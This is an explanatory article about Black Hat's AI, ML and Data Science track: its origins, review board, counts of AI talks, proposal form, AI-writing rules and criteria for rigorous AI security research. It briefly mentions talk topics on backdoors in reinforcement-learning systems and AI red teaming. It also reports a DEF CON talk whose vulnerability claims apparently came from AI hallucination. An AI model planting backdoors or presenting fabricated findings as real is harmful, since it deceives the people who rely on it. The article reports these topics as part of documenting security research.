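# Black Hat's AI, ML and Data Science track and how its review board selects talks

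## How the track began and who runs it

Black Hat is a series of computer security conferences. Jeff Moss founded it in 1997. He also founded the hacker convention DEF CON, according to ITWeb's *Jeff Moss*. The events company Informa now owns Black Hat. Black Hat USA takes place in Las Vegas each August and drew 20,000 people in 2025. Black Hat also holds events in Europe, Asia, Canada, India, and the Middle East and Africa.

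The research talks at these events are called Briefings. They run for 30 or 40 minutes, and a review board of outside security practitioners chooses them. Black Hat sorts the Briefings into subject categories called tracks. The AI, ML, and Data Science track has existed since 2020. "ML" stands for machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

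### What "spoke at Black Hat" can mean

A speaker's biography that mentions Black Hat may refer to a Briefing or to one of several other types of session, each with its own route for speakers. Black Hat (2026) announced all these types for its August 2026 event in Las Vegas and gave a count for most of them.

| Format | Who appears there | Black Hat USA 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Researchers whose proposals the review board accepted | Over 100 |
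| Sponsored Sessions | Companies that paid for a slot | Over 120 |
| Arsenal | Developers who answered a separate call for tools | 89 demonstrations, 20 lab sessions |
| Trainings | Instructors teaching technical courses | Over 100 |
| AI Summit | Speakers at a one-day event with its own advisory board | 4 August |

Sponsored Sessions, which companies pay for, outnumbered Briefings. The two also reach different audiences. Black Hat (2025) offered a Business pass for its 2025 event that covered the keynotes, the Main Stage, Arsenal and the Sponsored Sessions, but the description did not mention the Briefings. Companies cannot buy a Briefing. Under the rules in Black Hat's *Briefings Call for Papers* (2021), sponsorship played no part in selection, speakers could show an employer's logo on only two slides, and Black Hat paid one speaker per team a $1,000 honorarium.

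Arsenal is a space for informal demonstrations, mostly of open-source tools. A Briefing may include the release of a tool, but Black Hat (2026), in its guidance for the December 2026 London event, tells people whose talk is mainly about a tool to apply to Arsenal instead. A new AI security tool can therefore appear at Black Hat without going through the AI track.

The AI Summit is the easiest of these to confuse with the track. It belongs to a series of business conferences that Informa launched in 2016, and Black Hat (2024) described the series as a meeting place for executives, investors, technology enthusiasts and data specialists. The Summit first joined Black Hat USA in 2024, and Black Hat (2024) reported that it sold out in advance. Attendees buy a separate pass. On its page for the 2025 Summit, Black Hat (2025) invited sponsors to "shape the narrative of AI security alongside industry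 pioneers". The AI Summit (2026) named a presenting sponsor, eleven other sponsors and a five-member advisory board for the 2026 edition.

One of those five is Nathan Hamiel, the person most closely associated with the AI track, and this overlap has already caused confusion. The AI Summit's *Industry Veteran Nathan Hamiel Discusses AI Security Challenges and Opportunities* (2025) introduced him as the AI, machine learning and data science track lead "for The AI Summit". Black Hat's own biographies place that role on the review board, a separate body. Hamiel also spoke at the 2025 Summit about breaking into AI-powered developer tools, but that talk was not a Briefing.

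### From machine-learning talks to a track

Black Hat hosted talks on machine learning well before it had a track for them. In June 2015 it began promoting that summer's Briefings with three such talks, described in its *USA 2015* (2015). Bob Klein and Ryan Peters set out to show how an attacker could defeat the machine-learning malware detectors that security vendors were then selling. A second talk covered the practical problems of building a system that detects attacks and responds to them automatically. The third used deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, to identify types of network traffic. The programme thus already included both strands of the later track, attacking machine-learning systems and using them for defence.

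Black Hat had no separate category for this work for several more years. The new track that Black Hat (2018) advertised in that year's call for papers was Community, for topics that affect the wider security profession. None of the 18 tracks listed for Black Hat's London event in December 2019 is about AI, and none of their descriptions mentions machine learning. Speakers had to submit a machine learning proposal to the track that covered the problem it addressed. The 2015 talk on traffic identification, for instance, would probably have fitted Network Defense.

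On 4 February 2020, Black Hat (2020) opened its call for papers for that summer's Las Vegas event and announced two new tracks, "Defense" and "AI, ML & Data Science". The AI track had not been on the London list in December, so its start can be dated fairly closely. Proposals were due by 6 April. Black Hat also reorganised its categories more generally, introducing a Cyber-Physical Systems track for self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial control systems, and an AppSec track for secure development and web security. The AI track began more than two years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and public excitement grew over large language models (LLMs), the text-trained AI models behind chatbots. Its name, which includes "ML" and "Data Science" alongside "AI", fits the field as it stood in 2020.

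Justine Bone, then chief executive of the medical-device security company MedSec, was one of the track's first reviewers. In June 2020, in Black Hat's *Fast Chat with Justine Bone*, Bone called it "a new track" and said it had drawn more submissions than any other. Bone said one difficulty of the first year was that the subject brought together different kinds of experts who lacked a common vocabulary, and thought a shared lexicon for AI and security was one of the first requirements. The conference had gone virtual by then, so the track's first speakers presented online.

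### What belongs in the track

The track's scope is wide. Hamiel (2023), in *Black Hat AI Track Submissions*, wrote that the description has to be "a bit broad" because Black Hat "is a security conference and not an AI conference", and conceded that this can confuse people. Organisers of an AI conference could divide the subject by method or type of model, but Black Hat has one track for all of it and an audience made up mostly of security professionals. In October 2024, Black Hat said that the track "includes research beyond solely AI".

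A talk that names this track as its primary one must focus mainly on AI, machine learning or data science. Hamiel gave two examples. A talk about reverse engineering a particular piece of malware (taking the program apart to learn how it works) belongs in the Malware or Reverse Engineering track, even if the researcher used machine learning to do it. A talk about AI tools and methods for reverse engineering belongs in the AI track. The two projects might share most of their code, but the talks are meant to teach the audience different things.

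The AI talks Hamiel picked out ahead of the 2024 event, in Kudelski Security's *Black Hat USA 2024 Activities and Preview* (2024), show the resulting range. One offered practical lessons from a year of securing LLMs. Another covered Microsoft's use of LLMs in responding to reported vulnerabilities, and a third covered using LLMs to track a hacking group. Two concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. One of these dealt with hidden backdoors in such systems, and the other with using them to defend networks automatically. The last talk covered combining a neural network with symbolic reasoning to analyse malware with disguised code.

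Hamiel's view of the field also helps explain why a security conference would handle AI this way. In the July 2025 interview with The AI Summit, he argued that "most of AI security is just application and product security". The reasoning is that a model does nothing by itself, and the risks appear once a developer builds it into an application that can access data and has permission to act. On that view, experienced application testers are often the best people to judge AI security work. Not everyone who works on AI risk would equate the two fields so closely, but the view suits Black Hat's audience.

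AI research also appears in other tracks, including Human Factors, which covers how people make security decisions and how attackers influence them. Adam Shostack, the board member responsible for that track, wrote in *Blackhat and Human Factors* in early 2026 that its description had expanded the year before to include original ideas about generative AI, if they concern manipulating or influencing people. The description excludes simple ploys that rely on voice cloning or deepfake video. A study of how chatbots persuade employees to reveal their passwords might therefore go to the Human Factors track instead of the AI track.

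Each Black Hat proposal names a primary track and may name a secondary one, and the online archive lets visitors filter past talks by track. Shostack advises people who want a feel for the Human Factors track to concentrate on the talks that list it first. The same advice makes sense for AI. A talk that lists the AI track second may be mainly about something else, and anyone counting AI talks has to allow for that.

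### The review board

In May 2011, after running for 14 years, Black Hat announced its first formal content review board (Black Hat, 2011). The board had sixteen members, who would advise on strategy and help review and plan the conference programme. By 2021 the regular and guest boards together had nearly 70 members, according to Black Hat. In April 2024 the USA board alone had 67, according to Black Hat's published list, and Asia and Europe had separate boards. The Middle East and Africa event also has its own board, listed on the Black Hat MEA site.

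The most recent detailed roster is for Asia, where Black Hat's *Regional Review Board* listed 33 members and three guest reviewers in July 2026. Twelve of the 33 were also on the 2024 USA list, so adding the boards together would count many people twice. Most members are practitioners at companies such as Google Cloud, TikTok, Adobe and Cisco Talos, and a few are academics at institutions such as Korea University and the Politecnico di Milano.

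Black Hat's president, Suzy Pallett, said in SiliconANGLE's *How peer review keeps Black Hat’s global stage credible* (2026) that research reaches the stage only after independent review by a board separate from the event's organisers. The interviewer's company was a paid media partner of the conference, and some reviewers have ties to the event or its commercial partners. Neil Wyler, who reviews for both the USA and Asia events, has also worked on the Briefings staff for 22 years, according to Black Hat. Michael Bargury, an Asia guest reviewer, co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and was a commercial partner of Black Hat USA 2026. Neither tie shows that anyone made a biased decision. Experts in a young field tend to work for companies that sell products in it, so a board of practitioners will have such ties. "Independent" is best read as a claim that sponsors do not choose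 the talks.

Each track lead on the board is responsible for one subject. For example, Marina Krotofil, a specialist in industrial control systems, leads Cyber-Physical Systems. Besides reading proposals, the leads sort some of them into tracks. For the 2026 Las Vegas event, Black Hat added an "Unsure" option for researchers who could not tell where their work belonged, and the leads place those proposals. At the 2023 event, Hamiel spent much of the time asking attendees what they thought of the AI track and what they wanted from it. Hamiel hosted the first AI Track Meetup a year later, where attendees could discuss AI problems and ask for advice on submitting. The meetup ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

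### The reviewers who have spoken about AI

Hamiel is senior director of research at Kudelski Security, the Kudelski Group's cybersecurity division, and works on new technologies, including the safety and security of AI. Hamiel's biography in the 2019 version of Black Hat's *Regional Review Board* for Europe, which predates the track, mentions reviewing research for the conferences but not an AI track. By October 2023, Hamiel had seen a couple of years of submissions to the AI track. Black Hat's *Nathan Hamiel*, a speaker biography for the 2024 event, and the biography on its page for the 2025 AI Summit both list Hamiel as track lead.

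Hamiel may well still lead the track in late 2026, but prospective submitters should not assume so. A February 2026 copy of Kudelski Security's page *Nathan Hamiel* still includes review board membership in Hamiel's title, while the Summit's May 2026 announcement mentions only the job at Kudelski Security.

Bone made the comments in the track's first year, while also reviewing for the Policy and Community tracks, and was still on the USA board in April 2024. Shostack has written as the lead of a related track that accepts some AI work, but has not claimed to review for the AI track.

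Besides Bargury, the Asia roster includes two other members with relevant backgrounds: Ryan Flores, who leads a research team covering AI and data, and the guest reviewer Shenghao Ma, whose research interests include machine learning and malware analysis. Their biographies do not connect them with the AI track, and Black Hat's rosters do not show who scores the track's proposals. Outsiders therefore have to rely mostly on Hamiel, who has written at length about how reviewers judge AI research for the track. Colleagues who have not written about it may have different preferences.

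## How much AI work is submitted and accepted

Black Hat does not publish how many proposals the AI track receives or accepts. Its announcements give the total number of Briefings each year without a breakdown by track. Outsiders have mostly counted AI talks across the whole programme. Their totals can be higher or lower than the number of talks in the track, because the two groups of talks only partly overlap.

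By those counts, the share of Briefing titles at Black Hat USA that were recognisably about AI rose from about one in eleven in 2020 to at least one in five in 2026. A broader count puts the 2026 share at 29%.

### Proposals

Bone told Black Hat in 2020 that the new track had drawn the most submissions but gave no number, so the size of its lead is unknown. Still, researchers evidently wanted to present this kind of work well before ChatGPT appeared.

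By October 2023 the mix of submitters had changed. Hamiel wrote that in earlier years many proposals came from practitioners who already worked in the field and had some academic background. In 2023 excitement over LLMs brought "an influx of submissions", some from first-time presenters and people new to the subject. Hamiel was pleased, but noted that many proposals listed AI as their primary track when another would have suited them better, and that many used "AI" to describe work that had little to do with it. Even an exact count of proposals to the track would therefore overstate the amount of AI research submitted.

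The most recent figure is for submissions on all subjects. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE reported from its interview with Pallett that Black Hat had received "thousands of research submissions this year". The wording is the reporter's, and SiliconANGLE did not specify which events the figure includes.

The number of AI proposals has very probably risen since 2020, but none of these statements measures the rise.

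### Briefings

The total number of Briefings is easier to establish. Black Hat's *Registration* (2020) advertised more than 90 for that year's online event, and Black Hat (2021) announced over 90 for the next. Black Hat (2023) gave an exact figure, 98. Black Hat (2024) and Black Hat (2025) each announced more than 100.

Outside counts are more precise but do not always agree. *Hacker Summer Camp 2026* (2026), a study by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, counted 110 Briefings for 2025. Brook (2025), in *10 Black Hat talks we want to see in 2025*, found 118 sessions on the schedule before the event. Schedules change, and some entries are not talks. For instance, Thinkst's *Briefings AI Track Meetup* (2025) lists the track's discussion meetup as a session "presented at" Black Hat, although it had no formal presentations. Much larger totals usually include other formats. TechTarget's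 *Guide to the latest Black Hat Conference news* (2026) mentions more than 200 sessions in 2026, which makes sense only if the total includes the Sponsored Sessions.

InfoconDB's *Black Hat USA 2020* lists 90 Briefings, not counting the keynotes and closing sessions. Seven of the titles refer to AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks, and an eighth uses "adversarial attack", a term from machine-learning research. These eight make up 9% of the programme. The list does not show tracks, so some of the eight may have belonged to other tracks, and the AI track may have included talks whose titles don't suggest AI.

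InfoconDB's *Black Hat USA 2022* lists 53 Briefings for the first day of the event, which took place three months before ChatGPT's release. Three of them (6%) have recognisably AI-related titles, on graph neural networks, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot and the language model GPT-3. One day's programme is too small a sample to show that AI's share had fallen.

Rousseau (2026) gives the fullest count for 2026 in *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, written for Straiker, a company that sells AI security. A week before the Briefings, Rousseau counted 35 relevant talks out of 121. The table lists these counts beside the official totals.

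| Black Hat USA | Official total | Outside count of all Briefings | AI-related Briefings, in any track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | More than 90 | 90, from InfoconDB | 8 (9%), judged by title |
| 2021 | Over 90 | None found | None found |
| 2022 | None found | 53 on the first day, from InfoconDB | 3 of those 53 (6%), judged by title |
| 2023 | 98 | None found | None found |
| 2024 | Over 100 | None found | None found |
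| 2025 | More than 100 | 110 from Semgrep, 118 from Brook | None found |
| 2026 | Over 100 | 121, from Rousseau | 35 (29%), judged by subject |

The 2020 and 2026 shares in the table are not directly comparable, because a talk can be about AI without saying so in its title. Rousseau's article names 29 of the 35 talks, which allows a rough comparison by title. Of those titles, 26 mention AI, LLMs, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) or a product such as ChatGPT. By this measure, at least 26 of the 121 Briefings in 2026, or 21%, were about AI, more than double the 2020 share.

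The number of Briefings on other subjects did not fall. In 2020, 82 Briefings had titles that did not suggest AI, and in 2026, 86 were outside even Rousseau's broader count of AI talks. The programme grew by about 30 Briefings between those years, and AI talks account for most of the increase.

None of this gives the number of talks in the AI track, which a reader would have to count year by year in Black Hat's online archive.

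### Two company counts

Rousseau included any Briefing "directly relevant to AI security, AI red teaming, or LLM-assisted offensive security". Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The article's list is wider than Rousseau's criterion suggests, since it also covers defensive tools and policy. It includes "The Intent Gap: Where Every AI Regulation Falls Short" and Shostack's "Threat Modeling LLMs: The PHANTOM-B model". Such talks could reasonably belong to tracks on application security or policy, so the count of 35 is probably higher than the number in the AI track. Some of the six talks missing from the list may be policy panels, several of which the article mentions without naming.

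Semgrep's staff sorted by topic 2,295 talks from the 2025 and 2026 editions of Black Hat, DEF CON and BSidesLV, a smaller community conference held in Las Vegas the same week. They used a fixed list of 27 topics, and a talk could have several. Across the three events, the share of talks that discussed AI or machine learning rose by ten percentage points in a year. The topics were the same in both years, so a looser definition of AI cannot explain the rise.

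The result depends heavily on DEF CON, though. By Semgrep's figures, DEF CON held 874 sessions in 2025, more than three-quarters of the total, while Black Hat and BSidesLV had 249 talks between them. AI's share at Black Hat could therefore have risen by much more or much less than ten points without greatly changing the combined figure. The count for 2024 by the newsletter tl;dr sec (2024), which found more than 60 AI talks, has the same problem because it also combines the three events.

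Semgrep also looked for language about attack and defence. It classed 47 talks in 2026 as combining AI with offence, up from 23 in 2025, while talks combining AI with defence fell from 19 to 17. These counts again cover all three events and are small compared with the total number of AI talks. They suggest that most of the recent growth is in offensive work, but they are weak evidence of what Black Hat's reviewers prefer.

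Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Straiker benefits if security teams believe AI security is the field's main concern, and Rousseau's article calls it "unquestionably the dominant theme" of the conference. Semgrep sponsored all three events and sells tools that combine AI with rule-based code analysis, an approach its study recommends. Rousseau's count is fairly easy to check because the article names most of the talks. The ten-point rise Semgrep reports is harder to verify from its published article, which does not give a separate AI share for Black Hat.

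### The acceptance rate

Pallett's figure of "thousands" of proposals is only precise enough to estimate the acceptance rate roughly. If Black Hat USA 2026 received at least 2,000 proposals and accepted 121, the rate was at most about 6%. With 3,000 proposals, it would be about 4%.

The 6% acceptance rate is correct only if all those proposals were for Las Vegas, and some may have been for Black Hat's other events. If Las Vegas had received only 1,000 of them, the rate would have been about 12%. The 6% also covers the whole programme, so the AI track's own rate could be higher or lower.

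The number of Briefings places grows slowly, so when proposals increase sharply, most of the additional ones must be rejected. Cohen (2026), in *BHStats*, an independent project built on Black Hat's published schedules, counted 1,143 Briefings sessions at the USA event from 2016 to 2026, or about 104 a year. The 2026 figure is still provisional.

If the rate were 6%, a careful proposal would probably have a better chance than that, because the pool includes proposals that reviewers can turn down quickly, such as the 2023 ones that had little to do with AI. These lower the overall rate without offering much competition. Previous speakers fill a minority of the places. Semgrep found that 29 of Black Hat's speakers in 2026, or 12.2%, were returning, but the comparison appears to go back only to 2025, so some of the others may have presented in earlier years.

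### Whether AI has crowded out human risk

Some attendees in 2026 thought the programme had become too narrow. Forrester (2026), a research and advisory firm, called it "a code event through and through". It wrote that "human risk barely registered" and that the same was true of deepfakes and social engineering, which means manipulating people to get past security. Forrester's staff had also attended the AI Summit, the keynotes and the exhibition hall, so the complaint was about more than the Briefings. Two of its analysts, Jeff Pollard and Heidi Shey, contributed an AI talk, "The Intent Gap".

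Human risk did appear on the Briefings schedule. Shostack (2026), in *The Sessions I'm Genuinely Excited About at Black Hat 2026 (Adam's version)*, recommended "Managing Security Culture Half Life", "Scambuster: Social Engineering Scammers at Scale" and "You Can't Patch a Mental Model". Kymberlee Price, who is also on the USA review board, looks each year for talks on building a resilient security culture and thought the 2026 programme delivered them. Price also recommended the mental-model talk in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*. As board members, both writers had reason to like the programme, and they work for the same company, but the titles alone show that it included talks on human risk.

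Forrester's point is stronger as a complaint about proportion. Shostack's three titles make up about 2% of the 121 Briefings, against 29% for AI on Rousseau's count. Three is a minimum, since Shostack was recommending favourites and not listing every talk about people. But human risk was also a small part of the programme before the AI boom. Only about five of the 90 titles in InfoconDB's complete 2020 list refer to empathy, mental models, social engineering or the human side of security. One of those, "How I Created My Clone Using AI - Next-Gen Social Engineering", also counts as an AI talk.

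AI and human factors still overlap as subjects. Rousseau counted "You Can't Patch a Mental Model" as an AI talk, and Shostack recommended it out of an interest in human factors. In 2023, Fred Heiding gave a Briefing on phishing, which the news site GBHackers listed among that year's AI, machine learning and data science talks. In 2026, he co-presented "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of AI Security", which by Rousseau's description also covered AI-driven social engineering. Someone who looked only at the Human Factors track, or only for titles without AI in them, would miss some of the work on human risk.

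Forrester also thought AI had drawn attention away from industrial systems, connected devices, browsers and mobile security, though it was mainly criticizing the exhibition hall. Semgrep's study of the talks offers some support for this view. Between 2025 and 2026, talks on connected devices and hardware declined at all three Las Vegas events, as did talks on data privacy.

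## How a proposal is prepared and selected

Black Hat took proposals from 3 June to 22 July 2026 for talks in London on 9 and 10 December, and promised decisions by 25 September. Black Hat (2026) published the questions on the submission form as a separate document so researchers could draft their answers before logging in. A speaker could submit up to five proposals, each on different research, and at most two people could present a Briefing.

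Suppose a researcher has built an AI agent to search home router software for security flaws, and it has found several. This example raises most of the questions that submitters to the AI track face.

### Choosing a track

This researcher could propose two different talks. Under Hamiel's rule that AI must be the main subject, a talk about the router flaws belongs in another track, even though an agent found them. A talk about how the agent works, and how others could use it on different devices, fits the AI track.

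The choice of track largely decides who reads the proposal. Black Hat assigns reviewers to tracks, as board member Sheila Berta explains in *How to Become a Black Hat Speaker*, so specialists may never see a proposal in the wrong one. In Insinuator's *Some Quick Tips for Submitting a Talk to Black Hat or TROOPERS* (2017), a guest reviewer described a technically sound proposal that went to the wrong track. An early reviewer from another field misunderstood it and commented that it contained nothing new. Later reviewers read the comment and marked the proposal down too.

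Submitters now have more protection against this. Around 2018, Thomas Ptacek warned in *Black Hat Submission Advice* that Black Hat had no reliable process for moving a misplaced talk. For London in 2026, Black Hat told submitters that the board would move a proposal if necessary, though "starting in the right place helps". The "Unsure" option for the 2026 Las Vegas event served the same purpose. The router researcher can also name a secondary track, but submitting the same work to two tracks may lead to disqualification.

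### What reviewers learn from the form

The main fields on the London form each give reviewers something different to judge.

| Field | What the submitter provides | What reviewers can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 75 to 300 words on the problem, approach, findings and importance | Whether the talk has a result that practitioners would want to hear |
| Takeaways | Three specific things attendees will gain | Whether attendees could use the work |
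| Presentation outline | Topics, findings and results in detail | Whether the researcher has done the work and can fill the slot |
| Problem statement | The gap or limitation that the work addresses | Whether the problem is real |
| Novelty | How the work builds on or departs from earlier research | Whether the researcher knows the field and adds to it |
| Earlier release and other plans | Links, the percentage of new material, submissions elsewhere | Whether the audience will have seen it before |
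| New vulnerability | Technical details, affected systems, vendor notifications, patch status | Whether the flaw is plausible and the vendor has had warning |
| Demonstration | What the audience will see | Whether there is working evidence to show |
| Video sample | A past talk in English, or a two- to three-minute technical walkthrough | Whether the speaker can explain technical work |
| Employer's products | Related products, and a plan for staying neutral | Whether the talk could become a sales pitch |

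Black Hat publishes the abstract and takeaways of accepted talks, but only the board sees the outline. In *Secrets of Submitting to Black Hat*, board members Giuliano, Krotofil and Zanero say the outline should be the most detailed part of the proposal. Black Hat's *Call for Papers* (2024) for its 2025 Asia event says that detailed outlines "score higher". Proposals need not be long, though. Ptacek put the median accepted proposal at about 1,000 words, and the Insinuator reviewer thought one of Black Hat's own sample outlines was slightly too long.

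Hamiel objects to outlines that build suspense with questions such as "Did our approach work?" A question may suit the public abstract, but reviewers need the answer. In the router example, the outline should give the number of flaws, the devices affected and how the researcher confirmed each flaw.

Two accepted proposals that Black Hat offers as models give details about vendor disclosure. *Bypassing ARM's Memory Tagging Extension with a Side-Channel Attack*, by Kim, Park and colleagues, described a way around a processor feature that detects memory corruption. The researchers said they had notified the chip designer ARM in November 2023 and Google a month later. Google had decided not to fix the issues, and the researchers explained why they disagreed. An unpatched flaw evidently did not rule out acceptance. In his proposal on web timing attacks, James Kettle acknowledged that two vulnerabilities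 had not yet been reported to the vendors. He promised to replace the examples or hide the targets' names if any flaws remained unpatched, and planned a backup in case the live demonstration failed.

Kim and colleagues also disclosed that they had a paper on the same attack under review at USENIX Security, an academic conference. They said the Black Hat talk would focus on attacking real systems. Such overlap is acceptable if the submitter declares it, but Berta warns that publishing the findings before the event lowers a proposal's priority.

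The submission system can reject source code and images, and it accepts only plain-text attachments. Submitters can link to papers, slides or other files, but reviewers must be able to judge the proposal without them.

### Keeping the talk neutral

The employer question is important on a track where many researchers work for companies that sell AI security products. For Asia in 2025, Black Hat asked whether the employer sold a solution to the issue in the talk. For London in 2026, it broadened the question to cover any product or service related to the topic.

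Submitters may have such a product, but a sales pitch disqualifies them. Berta lists pitches among the main reasons for rejection, and Ptacek warns that reviewers will suspect one whenever a submitter's employer works in the area. Under its 2021 terms, Black Hat barred PR and marketing staff from submitting on a researcher's behalf. A speaker who gave a blatant pitch on stage could lose the fee and any chance of speaking again.

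In *New Year wish list of an Infosec Conference Content Reviewer*, Price (2017) repeats another researcher's test that a talk is a pitch if attendees must pay the speaker's employer to use what they learn. To avoid this while working for Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people for finding software flaws, Price used data and case studies from many companies in talks about such programmes and said so in the abstract. If the router researcher's employer sells the agent, the talk could compare it with competing tools and teach a method that works with any of them.

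### Scoring, debate and selection

Giuliano and colleagues described three steps in 2024. Board members score proposals, debate them on selection calls and then make the final selections.

Reviewers score proposals quickly. Ptacek wrote that ten reviewers read each proposal and spent about five minutes on it by default, or about 50 minutes in total. Each reviewer had more than 200 proposals to read. Price estimated five to ten minutes per review for security conferences generally. Help Net Security's *How to get your talk accepted at Black Hat*, an older, undated article, put the minimum review time for a thoughtful proposal at 30 minutes, when the Las Vegas event received just over 600 submissions. None of these figures is recent, but reviewers are unlikely to have more time for each proposal now that submissions number in the thousands.

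Reviewers can ask for more information. Black Hat's 2021 terms said they often asked researchers about a work's originality or the "audacity of claims made". But most proposals arrive just before the deadline, which Berta says leaves two or three weeks to review them and little time for questions. Submitting early gives the board a better chance to resolve doubts before scoring.

Submitters must not approach reviewers about a proposal's status or ask them for feedback. Black Hat's *Call for Papers* (2016) already prohibited contacting reviewers. Reviewers also have confidentiality obligations, and in 2021 they worked under a non-disclosure agreement with Black Hat and Informa. Confidentiality matters to researchers describing flaws that vendors have not fixed.

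Reviewers may debate more than the quality of a single proposal. SecTor, Black Hat's conference in Toronto, says its board meets for five or six hours to select talks and also considers the balance of the programme. Its reviewers assess the speaker too, and may turn down someone who received poor audience ratings at an earlier SecTor or Black Hat event. Black Hat has not published an equally detailed account for its other events.

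Several other rules do not appear in Black Hat's public guidance:

- **Scoring scale.** Black Hat does not publish the scale, the weight of each criterion or the score a proposal needs. The Insinuator reviewer knew of no official policy on how to review and thought a variety of approaches was healthy.
- **Anonymity.** No public rule promises that reviewers will not know who wrote a proposal, and the video sample makes this hard to imagine. In 2020 Justine Bone told Black Hat that proposing solutions was a good sign in a submission on attacks, especially from someone not "already known in industry". That remark makes sense only if reviewers see names. At DEF CON, reviewers openly prefer non-blind review because it helps discussion, according to Jericho (2018), in *A look into the DEF CON CFP review board*.
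- **Conflicts of interest.** Black Hat does not explain what happens when a colleague or competitor of a reviewer submits. SecTor states that its board has no financial interest in the event and disregards a submitter's employer and sponsorship. That covers the board's relationship with the conference, but not a reviewer's relationship with a submitter.

### The rule on AI-written text

The International Conference on Machine Learning banned text produced entirely by a large language model (LLM), as its *Clarification on Large Language Model Policy LLM* (2023) explained. Black Hat had a similar rule by its 2024 Las Vegas event. The version Shostack quoted that year prohibited submissions that "include text generated entirely from" an LLM, but let authors use one to edit or polish their own writing.

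For Asia in 2025, Black Hat kept the ban and also required submitters to declare whether they had used an LLM and explain how. Not every Black Hat event adopted the change, and Shostack was still quoting the older wording for the Las Vegas call that closed in March 2026.

The London rule is stricter and clearer, banning LLM-generated text "in any part" of a submission. The earlier wording, "generated entirely", left some doubt about paragraphs drafted by a model and reworked by a person. Authors may still use an LLM to refine what they have written or to help review earlier work, but "the research, analysis, and writing must be yours". The published list of fields no longer includes the disclosure question, so authors who want to explain their use of AI must do so elsewhere, such as in the optional message to the board.

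Reviewers have practical reasons to want such a rule. cryptax, who reviews for several security conferences, reports in *Reviewing the AI-generated submissions with AI* (2026) a growing number of AI-generated proposals with almost no technical value. cryptax built an AI agent to sort them and ran the model locally to keep the proposals confidential. The agent made no mistakes in picking out the very weak proposals, but it was much less reliable on the better ones, where cryptax changed the scores of six out of ten. Black Hat's public guidance does not cover whether its own reviewers may use such tools.

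### Research done with AI agents

The requirement that the research "must be yours" is harder to apply to the router project, since the agent found the flaws. Giuliano and colleagues went further in 2024, writing, "Don't use generative AI tools to derive your research". Read literally, that would exclude much current work on finding vulnerabilities. But Rousseau counted LLM-assisted offensive security among the subjects of the 2026 Las Vegas Briefings, so reviewers there evidently did not reject research just because it used an LLM.

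The most workable interpretation is that the agent is an instrument. If the researcher designed the agent, chose the targets, confirmed the flaws and can explain the failures, the research is the researcher's own. Someone who asks an off-the-shelf agent for vulnerabilities and submits whatever comes back has a much weaker claim to the work. A project in which an agent also chose the question, ran the tests and analysed the results falls between these cases, and Black Hat has not said publicly where it draws the line. Someone submitting such a project would do well to state in the proposal what the agent did and what people did.

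A smaller problem is that a proposal about manipulating a chatbot may need to quote the chatbot's output, which is LLM-generated text. ICML made an exception for text that was part of a paper's experimental analysis, but the London rule does not. Reviewers would probably tolerate a short, clearly labelled quotation, but describing the output and linking to a transcript is safer.

### How far this is peer review

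Jeff Moss said Black Hat was "very serious about peer review" when it announced its first review board in 2011, and the company's June 2026 announcement called the Briefings "peer-reviewed". Suzy Pallett told SiliconANGLE that passing review means a talk is useful, worth sharing and critical for the industry to hear. The term "peer review" is fair because experienced practitioners judge other practitioners' work, but it may mislead readers who know it from academic journals and conferences, where reviewers read a full paper.

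Black Hat's reviewers can tell from a proposal whether the idea is new to them, whether the claims fit together and whether the researcher understands earlier work. They can also watch the speaker and question claims that seem too bold. Black Hat's 2021 terms also listed accuracy among the things reviewers consider, but they have limited means of checking it because they may not have the complete method, data or code. Stefano Zanero, a long-serving board member, told Help Net Security that "we ask for an abstract and not a full academic paper". Black Hat has encouraged papers and given them priority in some years, but it accepted a talk by Kim and colleagues, who promised to write a paper later.

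This kind of review can accept a talk whose findings are false. At DEF CON in August 2025, a speaker presented 11 supposed vulnerabilities in eBPF, a part of the Linux operating system. Open-source security experts later found that none was a real security issue and saw signs that AI had produced the material. According to an industry source in The Stack's *Defcon eBPF bug talk was hallucinated* (2025), the slides did not exist when reviewers considered the proposal, and nothing in it was wrong enough to justify rejection. Black Hat's form might have given reviewers more information, because it covers vendor notifications and demonstration plans. But a submitter can describe a convincing demonstration that does not yet exist. Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode told The Stack that the reliable remedy is to require working code and steps that others can repeat independently. Black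 Hat does not require either with a proposal.

Academic review goes further into the evidence than Black Hat's does. The main difference is that academic reviewers assess a full paper, while Black Hat's board assesses a plan for a talk. At the USENIX Security Symposium, a paper submitted for 2026 could also go through up to two weeks of "shepherding", in which a reviewer oversees the authors' final changes. Reviewers do not normally repeat the experiments, so a false result can get through academic review too. Shostack notes that academic committees often do not count a Black Hat talk as a publication, so researchers can present work there and publish the full paper later.

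Black Hat posts slides and white papers on its website only if the speaker provides them, so outsiders may not have a paper to check even after the talk.

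## What reviewers count as rigorous AI security research

Black Hat publishes no standard for judging AI research. The closest thing is an article Hamiel wrote on 4 October 2023, and Black Hat still hosts a copy. It is one reviewer's advice from the first year of the LLM boom, when newcomers were sending the track a large number of proposals. Models have improved a lot since then, but most of the article is about how to show that a method works, and that advice has dated very little.

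### Hamiel's tests

The article's main complaints can serve as five tests. The last column of the table uses invented details to apply them to the researcher from the previous section whose AI agent searches router software for flaws.

| Test | Fault Hamiel saw in proposals | What the router researcher could write |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name the method? | Constant use of the term "AI" with no mention of the approach | An LLM agent reads the router's code, suggests flaws and tries to exploit each one |
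| Does it define success? | No criteria for judging the results | A flaw counts only if the exploit works on a physical router |
| Does it compare the method with older ones? | LLMs forced into tasks that already had good solutions | A conventional scanner searched the same software |
| Could someone reproduce it? | Too little detail to repeat the work | The model version, instructions, router software and checks |
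| Can attendees use it? | No practical takeaway | How to adapt the agent to other devices |

Hamiel was most surprised by the lack of results. Many proposals amounted to "We used LLMs for 'X'", and he wanted to know whether it had worked, how well, and how it compared with more traditional approaches. He suspected that these submitters had focused on getting something to run and never measured how effective it was. None of the main fields on the London form is specifically for benchmark results, so the outline is the best place for them.

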